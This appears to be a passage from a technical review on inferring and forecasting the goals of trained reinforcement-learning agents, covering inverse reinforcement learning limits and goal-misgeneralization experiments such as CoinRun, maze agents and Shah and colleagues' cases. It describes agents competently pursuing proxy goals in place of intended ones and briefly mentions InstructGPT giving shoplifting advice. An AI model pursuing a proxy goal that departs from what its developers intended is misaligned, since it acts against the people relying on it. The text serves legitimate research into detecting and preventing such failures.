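This result depends on strong assumptions. The agent must be optimal in every environment, which requires knowing the new dynamics each time. Its reward must stay the same, differ between states, and depend only on the state. The left-presser violates the last condition. Its choice of X in training implies that X is worth at least as much as Y, and its choice of Y after the swap implies the reverse. The only state-based reward that fits both choices gives X and Y the same value, so the observer would conclude that the agent is indifferent between them, even though it always presses left.

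Most observers can't freely choose an environment's dynamics. Amin and Singh also simulated an experimenter who could only build walls in a 10 × 10 grid, where one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. They first tried to infer the rewards from one maze at a time, using 100 random mazes and a range of settings for the fitting rule. Even the best attempt had an error above 5 on its worst square, more than half of the largest reward. To choose a series of mazes, they propose always picking the one guaranteed to eliminate the most candidate rewards. They prove that this strategy does nearly as well as the best possible one with only a logarithmic factor more mazes.

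These results concern identifying goals from behavior in many environments, which is more than training behavior alone normally provides. An observer who swaps the buttons and watches has already seen the behavior they wanted to forecast. The benefit is in predicting behavior in a third environment that neither the training nor the experiments covered. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) aims for this, and notes that earlier work with several environments mostly tried to reproduce good behavior in those same environments.

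### When the observer misjudges how the agent chooses

An observer who infers a goal from actions has to assume something about how goals produce actions. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask how wrong this assumption can be before the observer infers the wrong goal. They assume unlimited data and count an inferred reward as correct if it has the same optimal policies as the true one. A stricter standard requires both rewards to rank all policies in the same order.

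Suppose the button agent wants X but presses the wrong button 5% of the time. An observer who assumes perfect optimality treats every action as a best action, and so must conclude that X and Y are worth the same. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality infers from the 19 to 1 ratio of presses that the left button is better by ln 19 ÷ β, or about 2.9 ÷ β. If this observer has the wrong value of β, they will still identify the better button but misjudge how much better it is.

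Skalse and Abate prove that this contrast holds in general. The optimality model tolerates no error. The Boltzmann model gives the right optimal policies for any agent that takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. Under the stricter standard, it tolerates only errors in β.

None of the standard models is robust to errors about the transition dynamics or the discount rate. This seriously limits their use on trained networks, which may plan with a mistaken picture of their environment. The lamp planner that has never met a barrier plans as though every step to the right succeeds. An observer who analyzes its behavior with the real dynamics, rather than the ones it assumes, may infer that it wants to stand at the barrier.

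Skalse and Abate note that their negative result depends on requiring exactly the same optimal policies. A slightly wrong discount rate would presumably lead to similar policies, a case they leave for later work. Knowing something about the reward in advance can also help. For instance, if only one transition carries reward, the discount rate no longer affects which policies are optimal. If the true reward very probably belongs to a restricted class, such as sparse rewards, an observer who searches only that class can have a guarantee that holds with the same probability.

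Even a reward fitted using the right model of the agent may fail to predict its behavior if the dynamics or the discount rate change. But if the fitted reward has the right optimal policies, they remain right from any starting state. An observer who knows how an agent behaves throughout a maze can therefore use a fitted goal to predict what it will do from a new starting square, but generally not what it will do if the doors lead somewhere else.

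### Predicting an agent whose beliefs are unknown

The button agent knew about the swap, but an observer usually doesn't know what an agent believes about new conditions. Bellot and colleagues calculate how much the observer can still predict. They assume that the observer can see the utility the agent maximizes, and that the agent picks whichever decision its own world model rates highest. They also assume that the agent is grounded, meaning that its beliefs about what each decision does in the training environment are correct. Their results require only that some such world model would account for the network's behavior, not that the network contain one as a separate part.

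The observer can rule out a decision if it is worse than some alternative under every world model compatible with the training record. If only one decision remains, the forecast is certain.

The medical system chooses between treatments 0 and 1 for patients taking a second drug that holds their blood pressure at a certain level. In training, 40% of patients were at that level without the second drug. All of them did well on treatment 1, and half of them did well on treatment 0. The second drug changes nothing for these patients, so the system's beliefs about them are settled. Training never showed how the other 60% would do at that level, so the system may believe that all of them would do well or that none would. It may therefore expect treatment 1 to succeed in 40% to 100% of patients, and treatment 0 in 20% to 80%.

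The ranges overlap, so the observer can't rule out either treatment. In the worst case for treatment 1, the system rates it 0.4 and treatment 0 0.8. The observer could rule out treatment 0 only if the lowest possible estimate for treatment 1 exceeded the highest possible estimate for treatment 0. With the same success rates, this happens only if more than two thirds of the training patients were already at the new blood pressure level. The observer can predict the system well when training already included many cases like those the change produces.

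Weaker assumptions give weaker bounds. The table lists the lowest advantage the system could assign to each treatment over the other. A positive number would rule out the other treatment, and −1 means the training record provides no information.

| What the observer assumes | Treatment 1 over 0 | Treatment 0 over 1 |
|---|---|---|
| The system's beliefs about training are exact and its goal is known | −0.4 | −0.8 |
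| Its beliefs about training may be off by up to 0.1 in total variation distance | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| It pursues a proxy that counts at least 90% of good outcomes as good | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| It pursues a proxy with no known relation to the observed goal | −1 | −1 |
| It knows that something about blood pressure has changed, but nobody can specify what | −1 | −1 |

The last two rows matter most for forecasting. Bellot and colleagues prove that if the change is completely unspecified, no training record of any kind can rule out any decision. For example, if someone tells the button agent only that the wiring has changed, it may believe that either button now leads to X, so even an observer who is certain that it wants X can't predict which one it will press. In the row for an unrelated proxy, the observer doesn't know the goal, and the result is just as bad.

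More information about the new conditions helps, but not always enough. In another version of the example, the system moves to a hospital with older patients and knows that 90% of them have high blood pressure, compared with 40% in training. The bounds are −0.55 and −1, which still rule out neither treatment, although Bellot and colleagues note that the formula for this case is conservative and may miss some agents whose behavior is predictable. Observing an agent in several environments also tightens the bounds, as does knowing part of the causal structure, such as that nothing unobserved affects both blood pressure and recovery once some third factor is accounted for.

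### What internal evidence would have to show

An investigator who looks inside the button agent needs to find out whether it values the press or the outcome, and some accurate readings of the network would not show this. Many networks trained by reinforcement learning compute action values, which estimate the total discounted reward that will follow each action. In training, the left button has a value of 1 and the right button a value of 0 under all three rewards in the button table. Skalse and colleagues prove that even perfect knowledge of these values does not determine the reward, because reward can be redistributed among the possible next states without changing them. Reading the values from the network therefore adds nothing to a forecast about swapped buttons.

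The investigator would need to find out how the network arrives at the 1. If it has stored a value for pressing left, it will probably keep pressing left after the swap. If it predicts that pressing left leads to X and then looks up the value of X, it should switch. For the medical system, the investigator would also need to find out what outcomes the system predicts for the 60% of patients about whom training gives no information. Bellot and colleagues similarly conclude that making AI systems predictable will depend on designing or inferring their world models.

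Internal evidence narrows the set of possible goals, but a mistaken reading can exclude the true one. An investigator who reads "reach X" in a network whose goal is the button press itself will confidently predict the wrong button, while an observer who recognizes that training behavior fits both goals would give even odds. Suppose that both goals were equally likely beforehand and that such readings are right four times out of five, whichever goal the network has. After reading "reach X", the investigator should give the right-hand button a probability of 0.8. Estimating how reliable the readings are requires networks that someone has already tested with the buttons swapped.

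## Agents that kept their skills and pursued the wrong goal

The agent with two buttons is hypothetical, but researchers have trained real networks with the same kind of ambiguity and observed how they behaved when conditions changed. In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Koch, Langosco and colleagues presented what they believed were the first explicit demonstrations of agents that kept their skills but pursued the wrong goal. Their 2022 revision, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, added a formal definition and further tests. Ngo and colleagues cite the work in a section on misaligned internally represented goals, but the results are evidence that the agents had such goals only if an agent following a learned rule would have behaved differently in the same tests.

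### The coin at the end of the level

In the video game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin at the far right, its only source of reward. The game generates its levels automatically, so the agent can't succeed by memorizing one sequence of moves. Koch and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps, then moved the coin to a random reachable spot in each test level. The agent generally ignored the coin and competently made its way to the end of the level, picking up the coin only when it happened to run into it.

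To see how stable this failure was, they trained more agents in versions of the game that placed the coin at random in 2, 3, 6 or 11% of the training levels. In the tests, they counted runs in which an agent missed the coin and reached the end separately from runs in which it died or got stuck. Agents ran past the coin less often when more of their training levels had placed it at random. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) describes 2% as enough to prevent the failure in this game.

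Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and averaged the results over ten training runs. The agent's score hardly changed on levels where the coin was invisible, so the coins it did collect were ones it hit by chance on the way to the end. Agents trained on levels where the coin's position varied only within the last fifth of the level collected coins anywhere in the level.

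In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) compared a trained agent with a program that cannot have a goal, one that chose at random among moving right, jumping right and moving down and to the right. Over 50,000 levels with the coin in a random place, the program got the coin 55.50% of the time, against 59.13% for the trained agent. They attribute the small difference to the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters, lava and places where it could get stuck. In one level, the trained agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

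Their remedy for this ambiguity was a proprietary algorithm called ACE. It used unrewarded pictures from 50 of the changed levels to produce two candidate rewards that both fitted training, one for getting the coin and one for going right. An agent trained to maximize the average of the two got the coin 65.42% of the time. After a person picked the right candidate, the rate rose to 71.70%.

### What the policy and its critic had learned

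Koch and colleagues trained their agents with an actor-critic method, in which a shared network feeds two outputs. The actor is the policy. The critic estimates future reward, and training uses these estimates to evaluate the actor's choices. The critic therefore seems like a natural place to look for the agent's goal.

"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" (2022) tested the CoinRun critic on 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin. The critic's estimates of future reward were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. The paper also mapped how strongly each pixel influenced the estimate. The wall at the end of the level mattered at least as much as the coin, although the paper cautions that these maps are hard to read and that the coin may still have mattered somewhat.

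They then let the agent walk through the end wall. The critic's estimate peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall, where the coin usually stood in training. The agent walked through the wall all 114 times it reached it, whereas an agent acting on this estimate would have stopped at the wall or come back to it. Koch and colleagues conclude that the critic had learned to value the wall, the policy had learned to move right, and neither had learned to value the coin.

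In this test, a goal read from inside the network predicted the agent's behavior less accurately than a goal fitted to its behavior. An investigator who took the critic's values as the agent's goal would have predicted that it would stay at the wall, while an observer who had fitted the rule "move right" would have been correct. The critic's values gave the wrong prediction because a trained actor does not use the critic to choose its moves. Koch and colleagues did not examine the actor, so the result does not rule out a goal represented there.

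### Mazes, keys and chests

In their first maze experiment, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to reach a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the agent ignored it and went to the corner.

In the second experiment, the target was a yellow gem placed at random, so its position could not serve as a proxy. The test mazes contained a yellow star and a red gem, and the agent almost always went to the star. In the 2022 version, the training target was a yellow line, and the test mazes contained a yellow gem and a red line. The agent again chose the object with the target's color over the one with its shape.

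Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that this description of the proxy was too simple. Shrinking the image for the agent made the lines invisible about half the time but the gems only about a fifth of the time. They redrew the objects to remove this difference and used 5 × 5 mazes without dead ends, which cut the training time per agent from about 40 hours to 40 minutes. They trained 100 agents that differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes the network's starting parameters and the order of levels.

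Most of the 100 agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, but several navigated just as well and had no preference. When the line was green instead of red, many agents chose the line. This happens because images store separate values for red, green and blue, and yellow is full red plus full green. An agent can therefore detect a yellow target through either the red or the green values, and training does not favor either. An agent that uses the green values detects the yellow gem and the green line but not the red line.

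If this is right, agents that choose a green line over a red one should also choose the yellow gem over the red line. On black backgrounds, the first preference accounted for 56% of the variation in the second, less than Ramanauskas and Şimşek expected. Some unusual behavior also appears only in large samples. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one navigated well and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. A forecast based on one agent may therefore fail for another trained the same way.

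The third environment was a maze with keys and chests. The agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest took one key to open. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. In the test, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Sometimes it spent the rest of the run trying to reach the keys in its inventory, which the game displays in the top right corner of the screen.

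### Agents and devices

Koch and colleagues (2021) defined a "behavioral objective" to distinguish pursuing a wrong goal from incompetence. A system has a behavioral objective if describing it as pursuing that objective helps predict what it does, whether or not the system represents the objective. Because the description must help with prediction, the definition excludes trivial goals that could be attributed even to a bottle cap.

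The 2022 paper replaced this informal test with a calculation from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018), which describes a device directly by its mapping from inputs to outputs and an agent by the function it optimizes. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that a system is an agent rather than a device, from its behavior alone. By the 2022 paper's definition, a policy's goal misgeneralizes if, in the new conditions, the policy earns low reward and the agent description explains its behavior better than the device description does. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) calls this definition semi-formal because it does not specify what counts as low reward.

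For a goal *R* and a recorded path τ, the calculation imagines an agent that acts at random with probability ε and otherwise takes the best action for *R*. It then averages over all values of ε:

*p*(τ | *R*) = ∫₀¹ *p*_ε(τ | *R*) dε.

Averaging the result over every candidate goal gives the path's probability under the agent description. Doing the same with a list of simple rules instead of goals gives its probability under the device description.

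For the 2022 paper, Orseau ran the calculation on paths through a 20 × 20 grid, where each accessible square was a candidate goal. In the table, a smaller number means the description makes the path more probable.

| Behavior | Agent description (−log probability) | Device description (−log probability) | Probability that it is an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to a fixed goal from any starting square | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
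| Goes to the old square after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Moves at random unless it meets a memorized route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goes to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The calculation separates the misdirected policy in the second row from the incompetent one in the third. But these paths came from short scripts written to imitate each kind of behavior, not from trained networks. The competing devices were also very limited, since each could respond only to the type of square directly in front of it. A long table listing which way to step from each square to reach the corner would contain no goal and compare no outcomes, but it would produce the same paths, so the calculation would classify it as an agent. Adding such tables to the list of devices would probably not change this, because there are so many possible tables that each would have a tiny prior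 probability.

The calculation therefore shows that a goal is the more compact description of the behavior. That description can help with forecasting but gives little evidence about the mechanism. Koch and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments and that sensible starting probabilities for the goals are hard to choose. They also state that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimization, and that an agent's goal can misgeneralize without it.

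### Following the wrong leader

The definition in Shah and colleagues is also based on behavior and doesn't require a represented goal. It adds the condition that the model is still capable of the intended task in the new conditions, meaning that it would need only a little extra training or prompting, relative to learning from scratch, to do the task well. The definition applies to any learning system, including those trained without rewards.

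Their main example is the agent that visits colored spheres. The correct order changes in each run, and the agent gains reward for each correct sphere and loses reward for each wrong one. In training, an expert partner often visited the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learned to follow it and remember the order in case the partner disappeared. Shah and colleagues then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that always went to a wrong sphere next. The agent followed it and did far worse than a random policy, although its input included the reward it had just received, which was evidence of its mistakes.

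Training had also given this network the extra task of predicting its partner's position, so it probably encoded where the partner was. Shah and colleagues did not test how its movements depended on that encoding. They did not design the agent to fail, whereas they built some of their other examples for the purpose:

- **Monsters and shields.** An agent in a grid collects apples for reward and shields for protection from monsters. In training, each run lasted 25 steps, and monsters were nearly always present. In runs of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. An agent trained on runs of 100 steps, some of which outlasted the monsters, did not do this.
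- **Trees.** An agent earns reward for chopping down trees, which regrow more slowly when few are left. It learns continuously and never starts over. As it became better at chopping, it destroyed nearly all the trees, and it learned to chop sustainably only after a long period with almost no reward.
- **Arithmetic.** Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten examples of dialogues about expressions with two unknowns, in which the computer asked for each unknown value and then answered. Gopher handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly. When there were none, it still asked a question, such as "What's 6?", before answering.

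They list InstructGPT, which gave advice on stealing from a grocery store, as only a possible case. The people who rated its answers in training were told to put helpfulness above harmlessness, so training may have rewarded such answers.

### Training that seeks out the difference

Abdel Sadek and colleagues formalized what these experiments have in common. They compared a true goal with a proxy goal across many automatically generated levels. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal, as when the cheese is in the corner. It is *C*-distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy gets a return on the true goal more than *C* below the best possible. In a proxy-distinguishing shift, the share of *C*-distinguishing levels rises from α in training to β in deployment, and all other levels are non-distinguishing.

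Standard reinforcement learning maximizes average return over the training levels. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and training may stop at any policy within ε of the best average. A policy that always pursues the proxy loses no return on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on the others, so its average loss is at most α. If α ≤ ε, training may stop at this policy, which can then lose more than β*C* in deployment. With α = 0.01, *C* = 0.5 and β = 1, the policy loses at most 0.01 in training and can lose more than 0.5 in deployment.

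Their alternative is to minimize regret, the gap between a policy's return on a level and the best possible return on that level. In minimax-regret training, an adversary chooses the levels where the current policy's regret is largest, and the policy learns to reduce it. An agent that ignores the cheese will therefore be trained on many mazes where the cheese is away from the corner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that any policy within ε of the best worst-case regret is within ε of optimal in deployment, no matter how common distinguishing levels become.

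The tests used three small worlds modeled on the earlier experiments. In two of them, a mouse looked for cheese, which was usually in a corner in one world and usually on a dish in the other. The third had keys and chests. The standard method, which drew levels from a fixed mixture, failed in the corner and key worlds until about 10% of the training levels were distinguishing. In the dish world 1% was enough, so the 2% that worked in CoinRun is not a general threshold.

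The regret-based methods stored levels with high estimated regret and trained on them. The more advanced one, ACCEL, also randomly changed the stored levels. When ACCEL could calculate the exact best return for each level, it resisted misgeneralization in all three worlds at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels tested, down to one in 100,000.

The exact best return is rarely available, so a practical version has to estimate it from the highest return the agent has achieved on the level. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than the fixed mixture in the key world, where the agent was unlikely to earn a high return by chance on levels with few chests. The method also needs a way to reach distinguishing levels and a correct reward on them. When training contained no such levels, ACCEL succeeded only if its random changes could create them.

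All of these results concern behavior. Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured how much reward the agents earned and did not look inside the networks, though they write of moving the cheese until the agent "internalizes the correct goal".

### Would a rule have done the same?

For most of the tests, it is easy to think of a rule that predicts the same behavior as the proxy goal. The table lists a goal and a rule for each one.

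| Test | Goal that fits | Rule that fits | Does the test separate them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun with the coin moved | Reach the far right | Keep moving right and jump over hazards | No |
| CoinRun with a permeable wall | Get as far right as possible | Keep moving right and jump over hazards | No |
| Maze with the cheese moved | Reach the upper right corner | Step up or right whenever possible | Yes, because the rule would get stuck |
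| Maze with two objects | Reach something yellow | At each junction, take the turning that leads toward the brightest patch in one color channel | No |
| Keys and chests | Collect as many keys as possible | Head for any key in view | Partly |
| Spheres with the anti-expert | Visit the spheres in the partner's order | Stay close to the partner | No |
| Monsters and shields | Collect shields and apples | Head for the nearest shield or apple | No |
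| Trees | Chop as fast as possible | Head for the nearest tree and chop it | No |
| Arithmetic with no unknowns | Question the user at least once | Begin with a question | No |

The permeable wall test can distinguish the goal of reaching the wall from the goal of getting as far right as possible. It can't distinguish the goal of getting far right from the rule of only moving right, since both carry the agent through the wall. A better test would be a CoinRun level in which the only way to the far right first leads left. As with the barrier in the corridor example, an agent that planned to reach the far right would turn around, unlike one that only moved right.

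Koch and colleagues class both CoinRun and the maze with the moved cheese as cases where a simple habit of movement replaced the true goal, but a maze is harder to solve by habit. Their mazes come from Kruskal's algorithm, which in its standard form leaves exactly one route between any two squares, so an agent often has to move away from the corner to reach it. The agent must have learned more than a preferred direction. It may have planned a route, or it may have learned which way to turn at each junction from how the maze looks nearby, without comparing outcomes. Telling these apart requires testing the agent on unfamiliar kinds of maze or examining the network's internals, as later work on maze agents does.

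The agent's attempts to reach the keys in its inventory slightly favor the view that it follows a rule rather than plans. A planner that could predict the results of its actions would not try to reach those keys, since it already has them and cannot get to them. An agent that moves toward anything that looks like a key would make this mistake. But a planner would make it too if its encoding of "key" also responded to the inventory pictures.

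Some agents' behavior was also partway between what two different goals would predict. The agent trained on short runs with monsters collected more shields than agents trained on long runs, but fewer than it would have if it always preferred shields. In the corner world, Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested individual agents on one maze with the cheese in 122 different places. As the training improved, the agents reached the cheese in more of these places. If training had simply replaced the goal of reaching the corner with the goal of reaching the cheese, the change should have been more abrupt. The gradual change fits either two goals with shifting weights or a collection of rules that comes to cover more cases.

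Of the teams discussed here, only Koch and colleagues examined a network's internal values. They did so in the CoinRun critic and did not look for a goal in the policy. Shah and colleagues, Ramanauskas and Şimşek, Armstrong and colleagues, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues drew their conclusions about trained agents from behavior. None of these teams used a network's internals to predict, before the test, what it would do.

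Shah and colleagues describe one system that certainly has a represented goal, because they built it that way. It is a simple program, not a neural network, that books flights for a user called Alice. It scores each flight with a weighted sum of its price, its number of stops and whether it is at night, then picks the flight with the highest score. Alice's true weights are −1 for price, −5 for stops and −3 for night flights. Her past choices fit those weights, but they also fit 1, −5 and 2, which favor expensive flights at night, and the program happens to learn these.

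Now suppose the program must choose between a non-stop day flight with a price of 3 and a non-stop night flight with a price of 9. The true weights give scores of −3 and −12, so Alice would take the day flight. The learned weights give 3 and 11, so the program books the night flight. The program reproduces all of Alice's past choices, so an observer who had only those choices could not have predicted this one, but anyone who read the program's three weights could have.

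## How predictably policies generalize when no internal goal is known

An observer who can't look inside a network may still know more about it than how it behaved in training. Its developers may have disclosed its training tasks and their order, and the observer may have seen how similar networks behaved in changed conditions. Brown and Young tested how well this information predicts the behavior of maze agents. They trained 298 agents, 108 of them in mazes where the target was the only object. The others also met a distractor, an object that earned no reward, in at least part of their training. Some agents trained on a single target, while others went through a second stage, usually with a different target.

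The targets came in three colors (black, red and blue) and four shapes (cross, plus, diamond and ring). For the tests, Brown and Young added green and two shapes, circle and hollow diamond, that no target had had. These colors and shapes combine into 24 objects, which form 276 pairs. Brown and Young ran each agent on each pair in 100 mazes and recorded which object, if either, it reached first.

### Choices that fit a ranking

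Brown and Young first tested whether each agent's choices were consistent enough for a single score per object to account for them. The test assumes Boltzmann rationality, which here means that the agent picks A over B with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

Two options with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being picked. An option that scores 1 higher than the other is picked 73% of the time, and one that scores 2 higher is picked 88% of the time. Suppose an agent picks crosses over plusses 73% of the time, and plusses over rings 73% of the time. Crosses must then score 2 higher than rings, so the agent should pick crosses over rings 88% of the time. If it mostly picks rings instead, no set of scores can describe its choices.

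They computed the scores with the Elo method, which rates chess players from their results. For each agent, they fitted scores to three quarters of the pairs and predicted the remaining quarter, holding out a different quarter each time until they had predicted every pair. This gave the 89.73% accuracy on held-out choices, which excludes near-ties where the agent's preference was below 10 percentage points. The predicted probabilities were off by about 9 percentage points on average.

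Brown and Young fitted these scores to choices under the changed conditions, so the accuracy doesn't show that an observer could have predicted any of those choices from the agent's behavior in training. An agent that has only encountered red crosses walks to red crosses, and that behavior fits any ranking of the other 23 objects, just as one policy can be optimal for many reward functions.

The consistency also doesn't show that the agents represent goals. A rule such as "move toward whatever looks most like the target" would produce a consistent ranking too, based on visual resemblance.

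### What earlier training leaves behind

Brown and Young measured how much an agent valued a single feature by averaging the scores of all the objects that had it. Shape usually mattered more than color. The cross had the strongest influence, and black, the color of the maze walls, had the weakest. The balance depended on the target. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red things, while an agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red things and only weakly preferred diamonds.

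Preferences from the first stage of training lasted through the second. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds, although neither was rewarded in the second stage.

When the two targets shared a feature, training strengthened the agent's preference for that feature and limited its preference for the new one. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross valued crosses much less than one trained only on the red cross. This is probably because an agent that already seeks red objects earns most of the available reward as soon as the second stage begins, so further training has little to change. In some of these cases, the agent's reward didn't drop at all when the target changed.

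### Simulating the training

Brown and Young then tried to predict these preferences from the training history alone. Their method, latent policy gradients, simulates training in a model with ten adjustable numbers, while the real networks have 4.8 million parameters. The ten numbers, *w*, are called latent variables, but they are part of the model of the agent and were not read from the network.

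The model describes each object by a list φ of ten zeros and ones, one for each of the four colors and six shapes. A red cross has a one for "red" and a one for "cross". The value of an object is

*v* = φ · *Sw*,

where *S*, the saliency matrix, sets how strongly each latent variable affects the value of each feature. Its diagonal entries make some features count for more than others. Its off-diagonal entries let training on one feature change the value of another, since agents sometimes came to like or avoid features that their targets had lacked.

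A preference function turns values into choice probabilities. In a maze with objects *a* and *b*, whose values are *v*_a and *v*_b, the probabilities of reaching *a*, reaching *b* and reaching neither are proportional to e^*v*_a, e^*v*_b and 1.

The simulated training adjusts *w* to make the agent more likely to reach its target. If *p* is the probability of reaching the target when it is the only object, the model increases

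*J* = *p* + τ*h*(*p*),

where *h*(*p*), the entropy, is largest when *p* is one half. The entropy term stops the simulated agent from becoming perfectly reliable, and τ sets how much it counts. The gradient, which gives the direction and size of each adjustment to *w*, is

(1 − τ*v*) σ(*v*) (1 − σ(*v*)) *S*ᵀφ,

where σ is the logistic function from the formula for choosing between two objects. The first factor reaches zero when *v* = 1/τ, so training stops once the target has that value. Until then, every adjustment is along the same direction, *S*ᵀφ.

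A training stage that runs to completion therefore has a simple effect. Starting from *w*₀, it ends at

*w* = *w*₀ + *S*ᵀφ × (1/τ − φ · *Sw*₀) / ‖*S*ᵀφ‖².

Training projects *w* onto the closest setting that gives the target a value of 1/τ and leaves everything else unchanged. A second stage repeats the projection from where the first ended. A distractor complicates this because the simulated training also lowers the value of the distractor's features.

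### A red cross, then a red ring

This example uses invented numbers. Suppose *S* is diagonal, with 2 for every shape and 1 for every color, every latent variable starts at 0, and training stops when the target has a value of 5. For a red cross, *S*ᵀφ is 1 for "red" and 2 for "cross", and its squared length is 1 + 4 = 5. The target's value must rise from 0 to 5, so the multiplier is 5/5 = 1, and *w* becomes 1 for "red" and 2 for "cross". Multiplying by *S* again gives "red" alone a value of 1 and "cross" alone a value of 4.

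Shape is twice as salient as color in *S* but ends up worth four times as much, because *S* affects both how fast a latent variable grows and how much it counts. A black cross is therefore worth 4 and a red ring 1. Because of this difference of 3, the agent will choose the black cross about 95% of the time when it reaches either object. If we include runs in which it reaches neither, the model predicts that it will reach the black cross in about 94% of runs and the red ring in about 5%.

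Now suppose the agent trains on a red ring. The ring already has a value of 1 because it is red, so it needs to gain only 4, and the multiplier is 4/5 = 0.8. The table shows the result, along with the result when the two stages are reversed.

| Feature | After the red cross | Red cross, then red ring | Red ring, then red cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Cross | 4 | 4 | 3.2 |
| Ring | 0 | 3.2 | 4 |

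The table reproduces the patterns in the real agents. The cross keeps its value because no cross appeared in the second stage. The shared color becomes more valuable, and the new shape gains less than it would have without the earlier training. The agent trained on the cross first would pick a blue cross over a blue ring about 69% of the time, and reversing the stages reverses the preference. If the targets were a red cross and a black ring, which share no feature, the order would make no difference. Brown and Young likewise found strong order effects only when the two targets shared a feature.

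Their fitted numbers are less extreme than these. In the fitted model, training stops at a value of about 1.43 and the latent variables start slightly below zero, so an untrained agent tends not to pursue anything. With their fitted *S*, the projection formula predicts that an agent trained on a red cross will reach the black cross first in about 62% of the test mazes, the red ring first in 8%, and neither in 30%.

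### How good the forecasts were

The method has 57 parameters, shared by all the agents: the 55 entries of *S* that can differ from zero, τ, and the starting value of the latent variables. Brown and Young fitted them to make the forecasts match the agents' observed choices, and measured the remaining error with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, where smaller is better. They compared the full method with variants of it, some of them simpler.

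| Forecast | Agents held out at random | Fitted on one-stage training, tested on two-stage |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.153 | 0.185 |
| Ignores the order of the stages | 0.155 | 0.202 |
| Adds values for pairs of features, with no effects between features in *S* | 0.164 | 0.201 |
| No effects between features in *S* | 0.179 | 0.207 |
| Uses only the last target | 0.207 | 0.264 |
| Equal probability for every outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 |

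The forecasts in the middle column are real predictions, because the fitting excluded the training pipelines of the agents being forecast. Scores fitted directly to each agent's own test choices still leave an error of 0.092, the lowest that any method assuming Boltzmann rationality could reach. Measured against that limit, forecasts based only on an agent's training history close a little over three quarters of the gap between guessing and fitting to the agent's own choices.

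The right-hand column shows a harder test. Brown and Young fitted the method only to agents that had trained on a single target, then forecast the behavior of agents that had trained on two in sequence. The error rose but was still about half the error from assuming equal probabilities. In another test, they fitted the method to agents trained without distractors, and it predicted agents trained with distractors almost as well as it had predicted held-out agents.

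Leaving out the first target made the forecasts much worse, but leaving out only the order of the two targets barely mattered. For agents held out at random, omitting the order changed the error by less than the standard error. Brown and Young conclude that order effects are real but account for little of the variation in preferences, and that their method may not fully capture them.

They also report that the forecasts had the right direction 87.71% of the time when the "neither" outcome is counted and 79.03% when it is left out, though only for agents included in the fitting. The second figure is probably the fairer comparison with the 89.73% for the object scores, which also concern only the two objects. Leaving out "neither" doesn't change which object a forecast favors, so the two figures presumably differ because different pairs count as near-ties.

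A training history alone is not enough to make such forecasts, because the 57 numbers came from watching hundreds of related agents under the changed conditions. The method would have no data to fit for a new kind of network that nobody has tested this way. The numbers also may not transfer between environments, since Brown and Young's agents mostly generalized by shape, while the maze agents of Koch and colleagues chose color over shape.

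Brown and Young trained only one network for each pipeline, with one training algorithm, one network design, one kind of maze and at most two stages. They suggest that the many similar pipelines partly make up for the single runs. But forecasts based on the training pipeline can't predict differences caused by the random seed alone, like those that Ramanauskas and Şimşek found. Brown and Young also assume that an object's value is the sum of the values of its features, which suits objects that combine a color and a shape but might not suit more complicated goals.

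### Chess without search

Chess offers a larger test of how a policy generalizes, because most games soon reach positions that no one has played before. Conventional chess programs handle new positions by searching through possible continuations. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained networks to play without this search. They took 10 million games from the chess site Lichess and used Stockfish, a leading chess program, to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position, which gave them about 15 billion examples. The network learned to predict the estimate from the position and the move. During play, the program makes the legal move that the network rates highest.

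The largest network, with 270 million parameters, reached an Elo rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level, and 2299 against other programs. It solved 95.4% of a set of chess puzzles, about as many as AlphaZero, an earlier program, solved using search. Only 1.33% of the puzzles' starting positions were in the training data, so it can't have memorized most of the answers. Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, soon matched this strength with a thirtieth of the computation.

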